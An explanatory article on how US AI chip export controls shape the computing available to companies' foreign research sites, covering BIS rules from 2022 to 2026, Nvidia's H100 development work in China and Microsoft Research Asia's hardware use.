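# How AI chip export controls affect the computing available to companies' research sites abroad

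## What the controls restrict and how a research site gets computing

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get government permission before sending the most powerful AI processors to certain countries and companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. The first came in October 2022, and China has been the main target throughout. BIS explained its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said that China's armed forces use advanced computing to plan operations and design weapons, and that its government uses AI tools to watch citizens. It also said that China's policy of joining civilian and military research makes it harder to tell which goods will serve military ends.

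Many of the companies that these rules affect do research in several countries. An American firm may have a laboratory in Beijing, and a Chinese firm may have an engineering subsidiary in Singapore. The rules have no separate category for such research sites, meaning a company's labs or engineering units outside its home country. Whether a site can buy a chip depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who owns the buyer. A site that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent computing power.

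### Why AI research needs many linked chips

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is the usual example. A neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers, and training or running it mainly involves multiplying these tables. Most of the individual multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor has far fewer units and takes far longer.

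One chip is not enough to train a large model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. At 16 bits each, they fill 350 gigabytes of memory, and an H100 chip has 80. Training needs several times more memory than storing the parameters, because it must also keep track of how each one should change. Engineers therefore split the model and its training data across many chips, which exchange results at every step. A chip is idle while it waits for results from other chips, so the speed of the links between chips matters nearly as much as the speed of the chips.

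Research increases the demand for chips because a team rarely trains a model only once. It runs the same experiment with different settings, and each run occupies chips that another run could have used.

### Total processing performance

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by a number called total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation**

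Multiplying by bit length gives about the same result for 8-bit and 16-bit operations, because a chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations per second. The regulation's exact formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of combined multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the speed on a data sheet already includes the factor of 2 and can be used directly in the simpler formula.

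Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, in the version for large servers, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second (teraflops) at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. BIS ruled the shortcut out in its 2022 technical notes, which count only the speed on tables without skipped entries. That speed is half as high, about 989 teraflops, which gives:

**989 × 16 = 15,824**

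The 8-bit speed gives nearly the same result. At 32 bits, the H100 runs at only about 67 teraflops, which multiplied by 32 gives about 2,100, but BIS uses a chip's highest value at any bit length.

The performance threshold has been 4,800 since 2022, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip reaches it with 300 teraflops at 16 bits or 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Nvidia's older A100 is just above the threshold, scoring 4,992 with 312 teraflops at 16 bits. The H100 scores more than three times the threshold.

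Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance but not its memory speed or the speed of its links to other chips. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled a chip only if it met the TPP threshold and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS dropped the link-speed test a year later, and in 2026 it added one for memory speed.

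### The location rule and the headquarters rule

A seller can need a licence because of where the chip is going or where the buyer is headquartered. The location rule requires a licence for chips going to China or another country specified by BIS. The headquarters rule requires one for chips going anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

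For the two nationalities of company that matter most, the grounds combine as follows.

| | Site in China | Site outside China |
|---|---|---|
| **American company** | Location rule. BIS presumes denial, except that since January 2026 it reviews chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case. | No licence in most countries. In some others the location rule applies, and BIS presumes approval. |
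| **Chinese company** | Location rule, with the same review as for an American company. | Headquarters rule, since November 2023. BIS presumes denial, for H200-class chips too. |

A presumption of denial means BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. In case-by-case review, BIS starts with no presumption for or against approval.

The "some others" in the table are countries that BIS lists over national security or missile proliferation concerns, such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. American and Chinese companies' sites there both need a licence, which BIS expects to grant for the American sites and refuse for the Chinese ones.

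Neither rule restricts a site because of its staff's nationality. Export law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, but BIS exempted these "deemed exports" from the chip controls in 2022. It kept the exemption in 2023 and asked companies how a licence requirement would affect them. A Chinese engineer in an American company's California office can therefore work with technology that the company could not send to its Shanghai office without a licence.

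### Four rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China. The rule also covered chips made in foreign factories with American technology, software or equipment, including the factories in Taiwan that make Nvidia's chips. At this point the controls depended only on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy H100s.

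In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the headquarters rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, so that buyers could not get round the threshold by using more, smaller chips. A chip with the H100's design but an eighth of its size would have a TPP of only 1,978, but its density would still put it under control. Sellers of somewhat weaker chips could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection.

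**January 2025.** The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. BIS never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case licence review for users in China and Macau. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the seller meets conditions on supply, testing and security. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, and the H100 also falls under both limits. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere, so on paper a Chinese company now has a better chance of a licence for its office in Beijing than for its subsidiary in Singapore. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance relevant to such subsidiaries.

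### American-owned users in China

Law firms advising clients on the October 2022 rule disagreed about how it treated American companies' own operations in China. Some read it as providing for case-by-case review of any application for an American-owned user there. Others thought this applied only to equipment and materials for making chips. The difference is large for a research lab, which needs finished accelerators rather than chipmaking equipment.

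The text supports the narrower reading, in which the exception covers chipmaking items but not the advanced chips themselves. Section 742.6(b)(10) of the export regulations sets a presumption of denial for everything on its list, including the advanced chips. It then allows case-by-case review for users in China whose headquarters are in the United States or a partner country, but only for "semiconductor manufacturing items, such as semiconductor equipment". BIS described the exception in the same limited terms in its explanation at the front of the rule.

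The paragraph's history is further evidence that BIS did not intend the exception to cover chips. The version of October 7, 2022 dealt only with chipmaking equipment. Two weeks later BIS replaced it with a version that added advanced chips to the heading and the list. BIS could have extended the exception to chips then, but it left that sentence unchanged.

The wider reading probably comes from another part of the same document, where BIS summarised a separate control on supercomputers and chip factories. BIS wrote that it would presume denial except for certain users headquartered in the US or partner countries. The regulation itself limits this exception to factories that make advanced chips, though the summary, read alone, suggests a general exception for American owners. Supercomputers are not covered, whoever owns them. A parallel exception in the controls on the activities of US persons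 also applies only to chip factories. An American company's lab in Shanghai that wanted H100s in late 2022 therefore faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese company.

BIS can still grant a licence under a presumption of denial, but the presumption seems to discourage companies from applying. BIS expected the 2022 rule to bring 1,700 additional applications a year, but reported in 2023 that the first year had brought fewer. When it loosened the policy in 2026, it predicted 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review.

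American companies did get one concession on chips. A temporary general licence let companies from outside the listed countries keep assembling, inspecting and testing controlled chips in China if the final customers were elsewhere. It ran from October 2022 to April 2023, and BIS issued a similar one in the October 2023 rule that lasted until the end of 2025. These licences let an engineering team test a chip, but they did not let a lab in China receive one as its final user and train models on it.

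Later rules gave research sites no new advantage for being American-owned. In October 2023 BIS set a presumption of denial for all licence applications to send controlled chips to China, with no exception for American-owned users. The January 2025 rule changed nothing in practice because BIS did not enforce it. The January 2026 opening depends on where the user is, regardless of ownership, so an American lab in Beijing gained the same access as its Chinese neighbours. BIS kept the presumption of denial for everything outside the opening, again with no exception for American owners.

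The 2026 text relaxes the controls only for exports from the United States, which hurts multinational companies in particular. If an American company wants to move some H200s from a data centre in Japan to its lab in Beijing, that is a re-export, and the presumption of denial still applies.

### Three ways for a site to get computing

The licence rules restrict **chips on the site's own premises** most, because someone has to ship them there. A site in China that lawfully received its accelerators before the controls could keep them, and under BIS's 2022 exceptions it could also get repairs and software updates for them. It could not freely pass them on, because the licence requirement also covers transfers within China. In 2023 BIS confirmed that even sending an item to another firm for repair or storage counts as a transfer.

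The supercomputer control restricts buying large numbers of weaker, uncontrolled chips. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (roughly 1,200 cubic metres). About 3,000 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. A seller who knows that chips are going into such a machine in China needs a licence even if the chips are far below the TPP threshold. By 2023 BIS was asking the public whether ordinary commercial data centres would increasingly fall within the definition.

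**Chips rented locally.** A site can rent time on accelerators that another company runs in the same country. The 2022 and 2023 rules cover exporting, re-exporting or transferring a chip. They don't plainly forbid renting, because the tenant never receives a chip. The main limit is supply, since a Chinese data centre can rent out only chips it bought before the controls, chips it has bought under a licence or below the thresholds, and chips from Chinese manufacturers. Since January 2026, the seller of licensed H200-class chips has had to give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China, which would include an American-owned lab.

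Renting can give a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad access to chips it cannot buy. The headquarters rule stops the subsidiary from buying an H100 in Singapore, but the rule does not apply to an American or Singaporean cloud company that buys the chips for its own data centre.

**Remote access.** The site's staff can also use chips in another country over a network, often in their own company's data centres at home. This works well for training if the data may leave the country, because a run takes hours or days and a short network delay makes no difference. In advisory opinions from 2009 and 2011, BIS treated supplying computing power over a network as a service, and so not as an export of the machine.

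After the 2022 rule, a member of the public told BIS that Chinese users could get around it by renting servers. BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering a regulatory response, and it asked cloud companies how they might identify customers who were training large models. The headquarters rule partly addressed the problem. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up their own servers abroad to train models, but it did not restrict them from renting servers owned by others. BIS revised its rules again in November 2026.

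### Estimating what a site can train

Counting chips is not enough to compare a site with its company's best-equipped lab, because the chips differ in speed and the runs differ in length. A standard estimate combines these:

**operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time**

Peak speed is the rate at the bit length used in training. For a chip like the H100, peak speed in teraflops is the TPP divided by 16. The share of peak speed that chips achieve is the uncertain term. Chips lose time waiting for memory and one another, and large training runs commonly achieve between 30% and 50% of peak. The calculation below assumes 35%.

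Take 1,000 H100s running for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds:

**1,000 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 2.59 million ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations**

Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations by its developers' count, so this cluster could do it in ten or eleven days. A site with a single server of eight H100s would need about three and a half years. The computing gap is the ratio of the computing that a company's best-equipped lab can use to what the restricted site can use, which is 125 in this case.

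The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much computing a site loses by using weaker chips. A chip just under the 4,800 threshold has a peak of nearly 300 teraflops at 16 bits, so it takes about 3.3 of them to match one H100. In practice it takes more, because a larger group of chips has to exchange more data and achieves a lower share of its peak. An error in that share affects the ratio between two sites less than it affects either site's total. If both sites achieve 30% instead of 35%, the ratio does not change. But if the restricted site has slower links, its share is lower, and the formula understates the gap unless it uses a separate share for each site.

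Remote access can close this gap without any chip crossing a border. If the staff with the eight-chip server can log in to the 1,000-chip cluster and have full use of it, their gap falls from 125 to 1.

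## Nvidia's engineers in China and the development of the H100

Nvidia was still developing the H100, partly with engineers in China, when the US government first restricted exports of the company's best accelerators in August 2022. Remote access to a cluster lets people run computations, but it helps much less with getting a new chip working. For a few days, Nvidia faced the prospect of moving some of the remaining work out of China.

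### The filings of August and September 2022

On 26 August 2022, six weeks before BIS issued its first general rule on AI chips, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. This was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule. The notice took effect immediately and also covered complete systems containing the chips, and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. BIS used the same two tests in its October rule.

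WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* mostly covers a securities filing that Nvidia made on 31 August. Nvidia estimated that about $400 million in sales were at risk. It also needed a licence to export technology for supporting or developing the chips, which affected its own staff. Nvidia warned that it might not complete the H100 on time, might struggle to support existing A100 customers, and might have to "transition certain operations out of China". It was asking the US government to exempt its internal development and support work.

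The government agreed within a day. In a second filing on 1 September, which Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes, Nvidia said that it could now carry out:

- the exports, re-exports and in-country transfers needed to continue developing the H100
- exports needed to support American customers of the A100, until 1 March 2023
- order fulfilment and logistics for both chips through its Hong Kong facility, until 1 September 2023

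Reporters disagreed about when the permission for H100 development ended. Supply Chain Dive gave the March date, while BNN Bloomberg (2022) tied the permission to the Hong Kong facility and the September date. Nvidia itself did not attach either date to development. The question soon stopped mattering for the H100, because shipments began in the quarter that ended on 30 October 2022, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*.

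Nvidia did not describe the work that remained in China, but it was probably testing, software and support, with the circuit design already finished. An advanced chip takes months to manufacture and package, so a chip that customers received by October must have been through the factory before the notice arrived. The permission for in-country transfers is consistent with this, since it suggests that chips or technical data already in China had to pass from one company or site to another.

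Chinese buyers of the A100 and H100 got no relief, according to a Reuters report in The National (2022). The government had treated finishing a product in China for customers elsewhere differently from using it in China, and BIS kept that distinction in the rules that followed.

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, received a similar notice. Its spokesperson said the requirement would stop exports of the MI250 accelerator to China, according to Axios' *U.S. restricts chip sales to China* (2022). AMD did not announce any permission for engineering work like the one Nvidia received.

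### Why a chip engineer needs the chip

Engineers first describe a chip's circuits in a specialised programming language, then simulate them to check that they behave as intended, a step called verification. This work requires computers and design files but no finished chip.

When the first samples come back from the factory, engineers mount them on circuit boards, power them up, and check that they run at the planned speed, voltage and temperature. They test whether data moves correctly between the chip and its memory and between one chip and the next, and they get the chip's control software working on the real hardware. Some faults appear only when the chip is hot or under a particular load, and finding one can mean attaching probes to the board or replacing a part. An engineer in Shanghai can run test programs on a board in California, but someone in California has to do any work that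 requires touching it.

Remote access also does less to avoid export controls in chip development than in model training. A researcher who trains a model on a remote server needs only the results of the calculations, and BIS had treated selling computing power over a network as a service. An engineer debugging a chip needs to know how it works inside. Export law calls that information "technology", and sending it to China is an export, whether it is sent on paper or shown on a screen there. Even if Nvidia had kept every H100 in California and given its staff in China remote log-ins, it would still have needed permission to show them the technical data.

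For the same reason, the computing gap is a poor measure of what such a site loses. A test lab may need only a few H100s, so the eight-chip server that would take years to train GPT-3 could be enough. A thousand A100s would not help the lab find a fault in the H100. A training team can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but a team debugging a particular chip needs that chip. Customer support teams also usually need the hardware on which a customer's fault happened in order to reproduce it.

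### The temporary general licence

The October 2022 rule extended the controls from Nvidia and AMD to every seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security softened it with a temporary general licence, which let foreign-owned sites in China keep assembling and testing chips for customers elsewhere. Companies that met its terms did not have to apply. The bureau said it wanted to "minimize short term impact on the semiconductor supply chain".

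According to the law firm Pillsbury (2022), the licence covered controlled chips, computers containing them, and the related software and technology. An American company's lab in Shanghai could therefore receive the technical data it needed to test an H100 bound for a customer in Europe.

The licence lapsed in April 2023, and BIS did not replace it for six months. During that time, a company needed an individual licence unless it had its own authorisation, as Nvidia did for Hong Kong.

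The second version ran from 17 October 2023 to the end of 2025. Besides assembly, inspection and testing, it covered integration, quality assurance and distribution, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. The list does not include chip design. The finished items could not go to companies headquartered in China, even at their sites abroad. BIS also corrected an oversight from the year before by adding a separate exception that let eligible companies temporarily send foreign-made advanced chips to China for inspection, testing, calibration or repair. This exception suits a lab that needs a few samples for a short time.

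BIS later widened the general licence to include high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an accelerator's processor, and set different end dates for different items, according to the government notice *Revision BIS License Type C65*.

The general licence no longer applies. As of 15 April 2026, the paragraph of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *General Prohibitions* that used to contain it was marked "[Reserved]", meaning it was empty. A foreign company that wants to test a controlled accelerator in China now needs an individual licence or another exception, and BIS's default is to deny licences for Nvidia's newer data-centre products.

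### Deemed exports

The general licence covered chips and data sent to China. Showing data to a Chinese citizen in California is a deemed export, which BIS left out of the chip controls in October 2022. It also left out deemed re-exports, the equivalent in a third country such as Taiwan. Without these exclusions, Nvidia would have needed permission for Chinese citizens on the H100 team even in its American offices.

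eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* still contained the exclusion on 8 June 2026. The exclusion covers chip technology and software under both the China controls and the wider country controls. BIS amended the section in November 2026, but the exclusion most likely still applies, because the changes described in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) concern remote access and exports to five more countries.

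It does little for an office in Shanghai, though, because data sent there has actually crossed a border. The nationality of the person who reads it makes no difference, so an American engineer in that office needs the same licence as a Chinese colleague. The rules thus make it easier for a company to move its engineers to California than to send its data to Shanghai, and moving engineers may be part of what Nvidia meant by transferring operations out of China.

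The exclusion is also narrower for technology to develop or produce chips with gate-all-around transistors, which chipmakers are adopting. In these transistors, the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. The main exclusion does not cover Chinese citizens for this technology, although a separate general licence covers some cases. The H100 uses an older type of transistor, but this limit will matter more to Nvidia as its designs move to the newer one.

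In its August quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), Nvidia told investors that further export controls were likely to include limits on deemed exports, which could stop its research teams from keeping to schedule. Companies describe risks broadly in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence that BIS has a specific plan. It does show that Nvidia expects to depend on foreign engineers for its future chips.

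### Nvidia's work in China by 2026

In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia planned a research centre in Shanghai. According to TechNode's summary of the report, *NVIDIA reportedly plans to establish research center in Shanghai* (2025), the company already had about 2,000 people in the city, mostly in sales and support. The centre would adapt products for Chinese customers and contribute to worldwide research on chip verification, product optimisation and autonomous driving. According to TrendForce's account of the same report, core design and manufacturing would stay abroad because moving intellectual property to China could create legal risks.

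An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that the company was not sending designs for its graphics processors (GPUs, the family that includes the H100) to China "to be modified to comply with export controls", according to OODAloop's *Nvidia says it is not sending GPU designs to China*. This statement ruled out only that use of the designs. An unnamed source went further in the CNBC report that NBC San Diego carried, saying that Nvidia was sending no GPU designs or other intellectual property to the new space, which it was leasing for existing staff.

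The source's claim is hard to reconcile with the reported plan to verify chip designs in Shanghai, because engineers cannot check a circuit without seeing at least part of its description. Both could be true, and lawful, if the team works on chips below the control thresholds, such as most gaming products, or if Nvidia holds licences for specific technical data. Nvidia's statement does not make clear which products the Shanghai team verifies.

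Two US senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, pressed Nvidia on this in a letter of 28 May 2025 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). They argued that the company's most valuable property is knowledge and digital designs, which can leak without a physical trace. They cited job advertisements for engineers in Shanghai, including one for a role guiding the development of "next-generation deep learning hardware and software". They said former Nvidia employees in China had founded Biren, a Chinese chip company now under US sanctions. They also asked how the planned work would differ from what Nvidia already did in China.

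The advertisements are evidence that Nvidia wanted hardware engineers in Shanghai, but not that those engineers would receive controlled designs. The Biren example is the stronger part of the letter, and it is an argument against having engineers in China at all, because the chip controls do not stop engineers who learn their trade on unrestricted products from taking that skill to a competitor.

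*NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang visits China, inspects new Shanghai office* (TechNode, 2026) quotes unnamed people as saying that by January 2026 Nvidia had nearly 4,000 employees in China, 50% to 60% more than a few years earlier, with more than 2,000 of them at the Shanghai research and development centre. Nvidia has not confirmed these figures in its filings. The Shanghai number is close to the 2,000 staff, mainly in sales and support, reported eight months earlier, so many of the new centre's staff may be existing employees who moved there and are now described as research staff.

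The growth across China is harder to explain away, especially as Nvidia's business there was shrinking. China accounted for about 26% of the company's revenue in 2022, according to TechNode's *US bans Nvidia and AMD from shipping high-performance GPU chips to China* (2022). In its August 2026 report, Nvidia said it was "effectively foreclosed" from competing in China's data-centre market, though it could still ship uncontrolled gaming and workstation chips there. Engineers in Shanghai can work on those chips without the controlled ones.

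## Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing

Nvidia's engineers in Shanghai need specific chips on site. An AI research lab can train most models on several kinds of accelerator, but it needs far more chips, either on site or over a network. Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998, has the fullest public record of any American AI lab in China. Reporters have interviewed people who know the lab, two congressional committees have questioned Microsoft's president about the company's work in China, and the lab's papers often list the hardware its researchers used.

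### The lab and its place in Microsoft

*Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (Weise, Metz and McCabe, *New York Times*, 2024) reports that about 800 people worked at the lab in January 2024. Microsoft had about 10,000 employees in China, a figure its president, Brad Smith, accepted at a Senate hearing in September 2023. Those outside the lab include engineers who work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Many reports about Microsoft moving "AI staff" out of China concern those engineers more than the lab.

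According to Microsoft Research Asia's *About us*, the lab does basic and applied research in fields that include the foundations of computing, systems that combine several kinds of input, and AI for industry and science. Its best-known result is the residual network, which Kaiming He and three colleagues designed in 2015. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes it possible to train networks more than a hundred layers deep. Nearly all large language models now use this technique.

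The lab has also trained many future leaders of its Chinese competitors. Its former staff include senior leaders at the AI companies SenseTime and DeepSeek, according to Reuters' *Microsoft retreats in China*, published in August 2026. The Dispatch's *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* also lists a chief technology officer of Alibaba and a chief scientist of Baidu. Microsoft earns only about 1.5% of its revenue in China, so sales there can hardly justify the lab. Two of Reuters' sources said Microsoft stayed in China partly to keep access to Chinese engineers.

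### Microsoft's own limits

Some of the limits on the lab are unrelated to chips. In the September 2023 session transcribed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-154*, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked Smith whether Microsoft was too entangled with China. Smith replied that the company did not work on quantum computing there, provide facial recognition services or focus on synthetic media, meaning AI-made images, sound or video. Hawley then brought up a collection of 10 million photographs of faces that Microsoft had released in 2016 and later withdrawn. He said China had used it to train its surveillance software. Smith said he was not familiar with that and would look into it.

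Microsoft told the *New York Times* that the restrictions on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media applied to the lab. It also refused to hire or work with people from universities tied to China's military. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Microsoft kept its researchers in China off the small teams that tried GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, before its release.

BIS did not require any of these limits when Microsoft adopted them. It first controlled quantum computers broadly in September 2024, a year after Smith's testimony. Buying more accelerators would not have lifted any of the limits, so a study that attributed every gap in the lab's research to the chip rules would be wrong about the gaps these limits caused.

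The GPT-4 restriction is the odd one because Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to Chinese companies through Azure, according to Reuters, even though OpenAI does not serve China. A Chinese retailer could therefore use a model that Microsoft's scientists in Beijing had not been allowed to test. The likely reason is that customers only send questions to a finished product and read the answers, while a team with early access sees an unfinished system and may learn how its developers built it. The lab later used GPT-4, as its papers show.

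Reuters attributes the limits on Microsoft's China-based engineers to "US export controls on chips and AI models". This is right for chips. The main attempt to control models was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have covered the parameters of the largest closed models, but BIS never enforced it. The limits on models therefore came mostly from Microsoft and OpenAI, perhaps because they expected rules that did not come.

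### What the chip rules did in Beijing and Vancouver

Under the location rule, the lab could keep the accelerators it already had, but it was no more likely than a Chinese buyer to get a licence for new ones. Renting locally did not help much, because the rule also applies to chips bound for Microsoft's data centres in China. Smith told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2024 that Microsoft runs those data centres mainly for multinational companies. The lab's remaining source of computing was remote access to Microsoft's machines in other countries.

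In 2023 Microsoft set up an outpost of the lab in Vancouver. Two people with knowledge of the lab told the *New York Times* that researchers there could "freely" use the computing power and the OpenAI systems that leading research requires. An American company needs no licence to install H100s in Canada. The chip controls do not depend on the nationality of staff, so a Chinese citizen who moved from Beijing to Vancouver could work with the chips there from the first day.

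The comparison is useful but rough. The *Times* sources did not say how many chips either city had. They also mentioned computing power and OpenAI's systems together, although the two were restricted separately and for different reasons. A Beijing researcher who lacked only H100s or only GPT-4 would still have envied colleagues in Vancouver. If BIS had abolished the chip rules in 2024, part of the difference would probably have remained.

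### Moving the staff

The *Financial Times* first reported the Vancouver plan in June 2023. Techcouver's *Microsoft's AI Researchers Move from China to Vancouver Amid Growing Tensions* (2023), summarizing that report, put the number of people moving at 20 to 40, which Microsoft called inaccurate, and said the company wanted to stop Chinese tech groups from poaching them. Microsoft described the plan as a new lab that would draw staff from around the world and work more closely with the company's engineers in Vancouver, according to TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023). Neither explanation mentions chips. Microsoft Research Asia soon denied that it was leaving China altogether, according to Pandaily's *Microsoft Research Asia Refutes Rumors of Relocating from China to Canada* (2023).

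It is unclear how close Microsoft came to closing the lab. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, told the *New York Times* that nobody had discussed or advocated closing it. The newspaper's own sources said that the idea had come up but that the company's leaders preferred to keep the lab. In 2026 two people told Reuters that Microsoft had considered closing it but chose to relocate some of its best staff instead. Lee's denial is hard to reconcile with either account, unless he meant that nobody had made a formal proposal. Another source told Reuters that in 2023 Microsoft had considered leaving the Chinese market entirely. If so, the lab would have been only one part of a much larger decision.

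Since the controls began, the lab has opened sites in Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore. An American company can buy H100s for any of the three without a licence, so the choice of sites is consistent with Microsoft moving research to where the chips were. It is also consistent with Microsoft looking for staff, customers and official goodwill in other parts of Asia. Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026) stresses links with the government, universities and industry.

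The largest relocation offer went to staff outside the lab. In May 2024 Microsoft offered transfers to 700 to 800 people in China, mostly engineers with Chinese nationality working on machine learning and cloud computing. The destinations were the United States, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft is asking China-based AI employees to relocate* (2024), which drew on the *Wall Street Journal*.

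Microsoft called the transfers optional. It told the state-run newspaper China Daily that anyone who stayed could continue in their current position, the South China Morning Post reported. But a month later, Smith told the House committee that the staff would have to leave China to keep their jobs. He may have been closer to the truth, since Microsoft had good reason to reassure its staff in a public statement. However, he was speaking to lawmakers who wanted to hear that Microsoft was shrinking in China, and he offered the transfers as proof.

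Reuters later gave a higher figure, citing sources who said that Microsoft offered relocation to 1,000 top engineers in 2024 and that only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do top-level research and stay near their families.

This is a poor measure of how much anyone valued the chips. Most of the engineers worked on cloud software, and some may never have needed an H100. Their choice depended on schools, parents and salaries as much as on computing. Where the engineers who left went is more informative, because a Chinese company in Beijing is subject to the same location rule as Microsoft's lab. If engineers could do top-level research there, either the Chinese companies had bought enough chips before the rules tightened, or Microsoft's own restrictions limited its staff more than BIS's rules did.

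### The hardware in the lab's papers

The lab's papers give figures for computing, which are more specific than an anonymous source's statement that it was scarce. Six papers from 2023 to 2025 that carry the lab's name cover most of the kinds of language-model research it published in those years.

In June 2023, Peng, Wang, Dong and colleagues published *Kosmos-2*, a model that links words in a description to places in an image. They trained it for about a day on 256 Nvidia V100 chips, which date from 2017. A V100 reaches 125 teraflops at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,000. That is low enough that BIS has never controlled it, so the chips could have been anywhere, including Beijing.

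A month later, in *Retentive Network*, Sun, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing the Transformer, the design behind most language models, with one whose memory use doesn't grow as the text gets longer. They trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters on 512 of AMD's MI200 accelerators. That family includes the MI250, which AMD could no longer export to China after its notice of August 2022. AMD had been selling the chips since 2021, so the lab could have bought some before then. But Microsoft had announced in May 2022 that Azure would install large clusters of them, so the team more likely used Azure than chips installed at the Beijing lab.

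It is possible to estimate how long the lab needed them. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. Two of the six go on the model's prediction and four on working out how to correct it:

**6 × 6.7 billion parameters × 100 billion tokens ≈ 4 × 10²¹ operations**

The 512 MI200s would finish that in about 17 hours, assuming a peak of about 362 teraflops per chip and 35% of peak speed in practice. The cluster was large, with the peak speed of about 190 H100s, but the lab's biggest model took less than a day on it.

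*LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used much less computing. It extended the amount of text an existing model can take in at once to more than two million tokens. Language models mark the position of each word with a set of rotating values, and the rotation becomes unreliable beyond the lengths used in training. The team searched for a way to rescale the rotation and then briefly retrained the model. All the experiments ran on 16 A100s, which the lab could have owned since before the controls.

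The next two papers used chips that the lab could not have. In *rStar-Math* (2025), Guan, Zhang, Liu and colleagues taught models of up to 7 billion parameters to solve competition mathematics by generating many step-by-step solutions, checking them by running code, and training on the ones that worked. The first round of solutions came from DeepSeek's openly available coding model, which ran for about two weeks on 80 H100s. Later rounds used the team's own small models on 60 A100s and each took three days to a week. The team also used GPT-4 to write extra practice problems, so by then the lab could use OpenAI's released models, regardless of Microsoft's policy on early access.

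In August 2025 Shang, Liu, Zhu and colleagues followed this with *rStar2-Agent*. They started from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, and rewarded it for solving mathematics problems using Python code that it wrote and ran. When choosing which attempts to train on, the team favoured correct ones with few coding errors, because training on a lucky right answer after several failed programs reinforces the mistakes. After 510 training steps, which took a week on 64 of AMD's MI300X accelerators, the model scored higher on an American school mathematics contest than DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly fifty times its size.

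AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023. Its TPP is about 20,900, more than four times the threshold, so the location rule covered it from its first day on sale. Export controls covered the H100 before Nvidia shipped any. Neither chip could lawfully have reached the Beijing lab without a licence, so the 80 H100s and 64 MI300Xs were almost certainly in another country.

That leaves two ways the lab could have used them. Researchers in Beijing may have logged in to Azure machines abroad, which BIS had long treated as a service and which its November 2026 rule addresses. Or colleagues in Vancouver may have run the jobs, since papers under the lab's name can now come from any of six cities. The papers do not show which happened. Either way, researchers publishing under the name of a Beijing-based lab were using the same kinds of chips as engineers in the United States.

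The last paper is about reducing the computing and memory needed to run a model. Ma, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained *BitNet b1.58 2B4T*, a model of 2 billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens. Each parameter is −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits (log₂3) to encode, compared with 16 in most models. The parameters therefore fill about 0.4 gigabytes instead of 4, and the chip replaces most multiplications with additions and changes of sign. The team ran the finished model on a laptop with an ordinary Intel processor.

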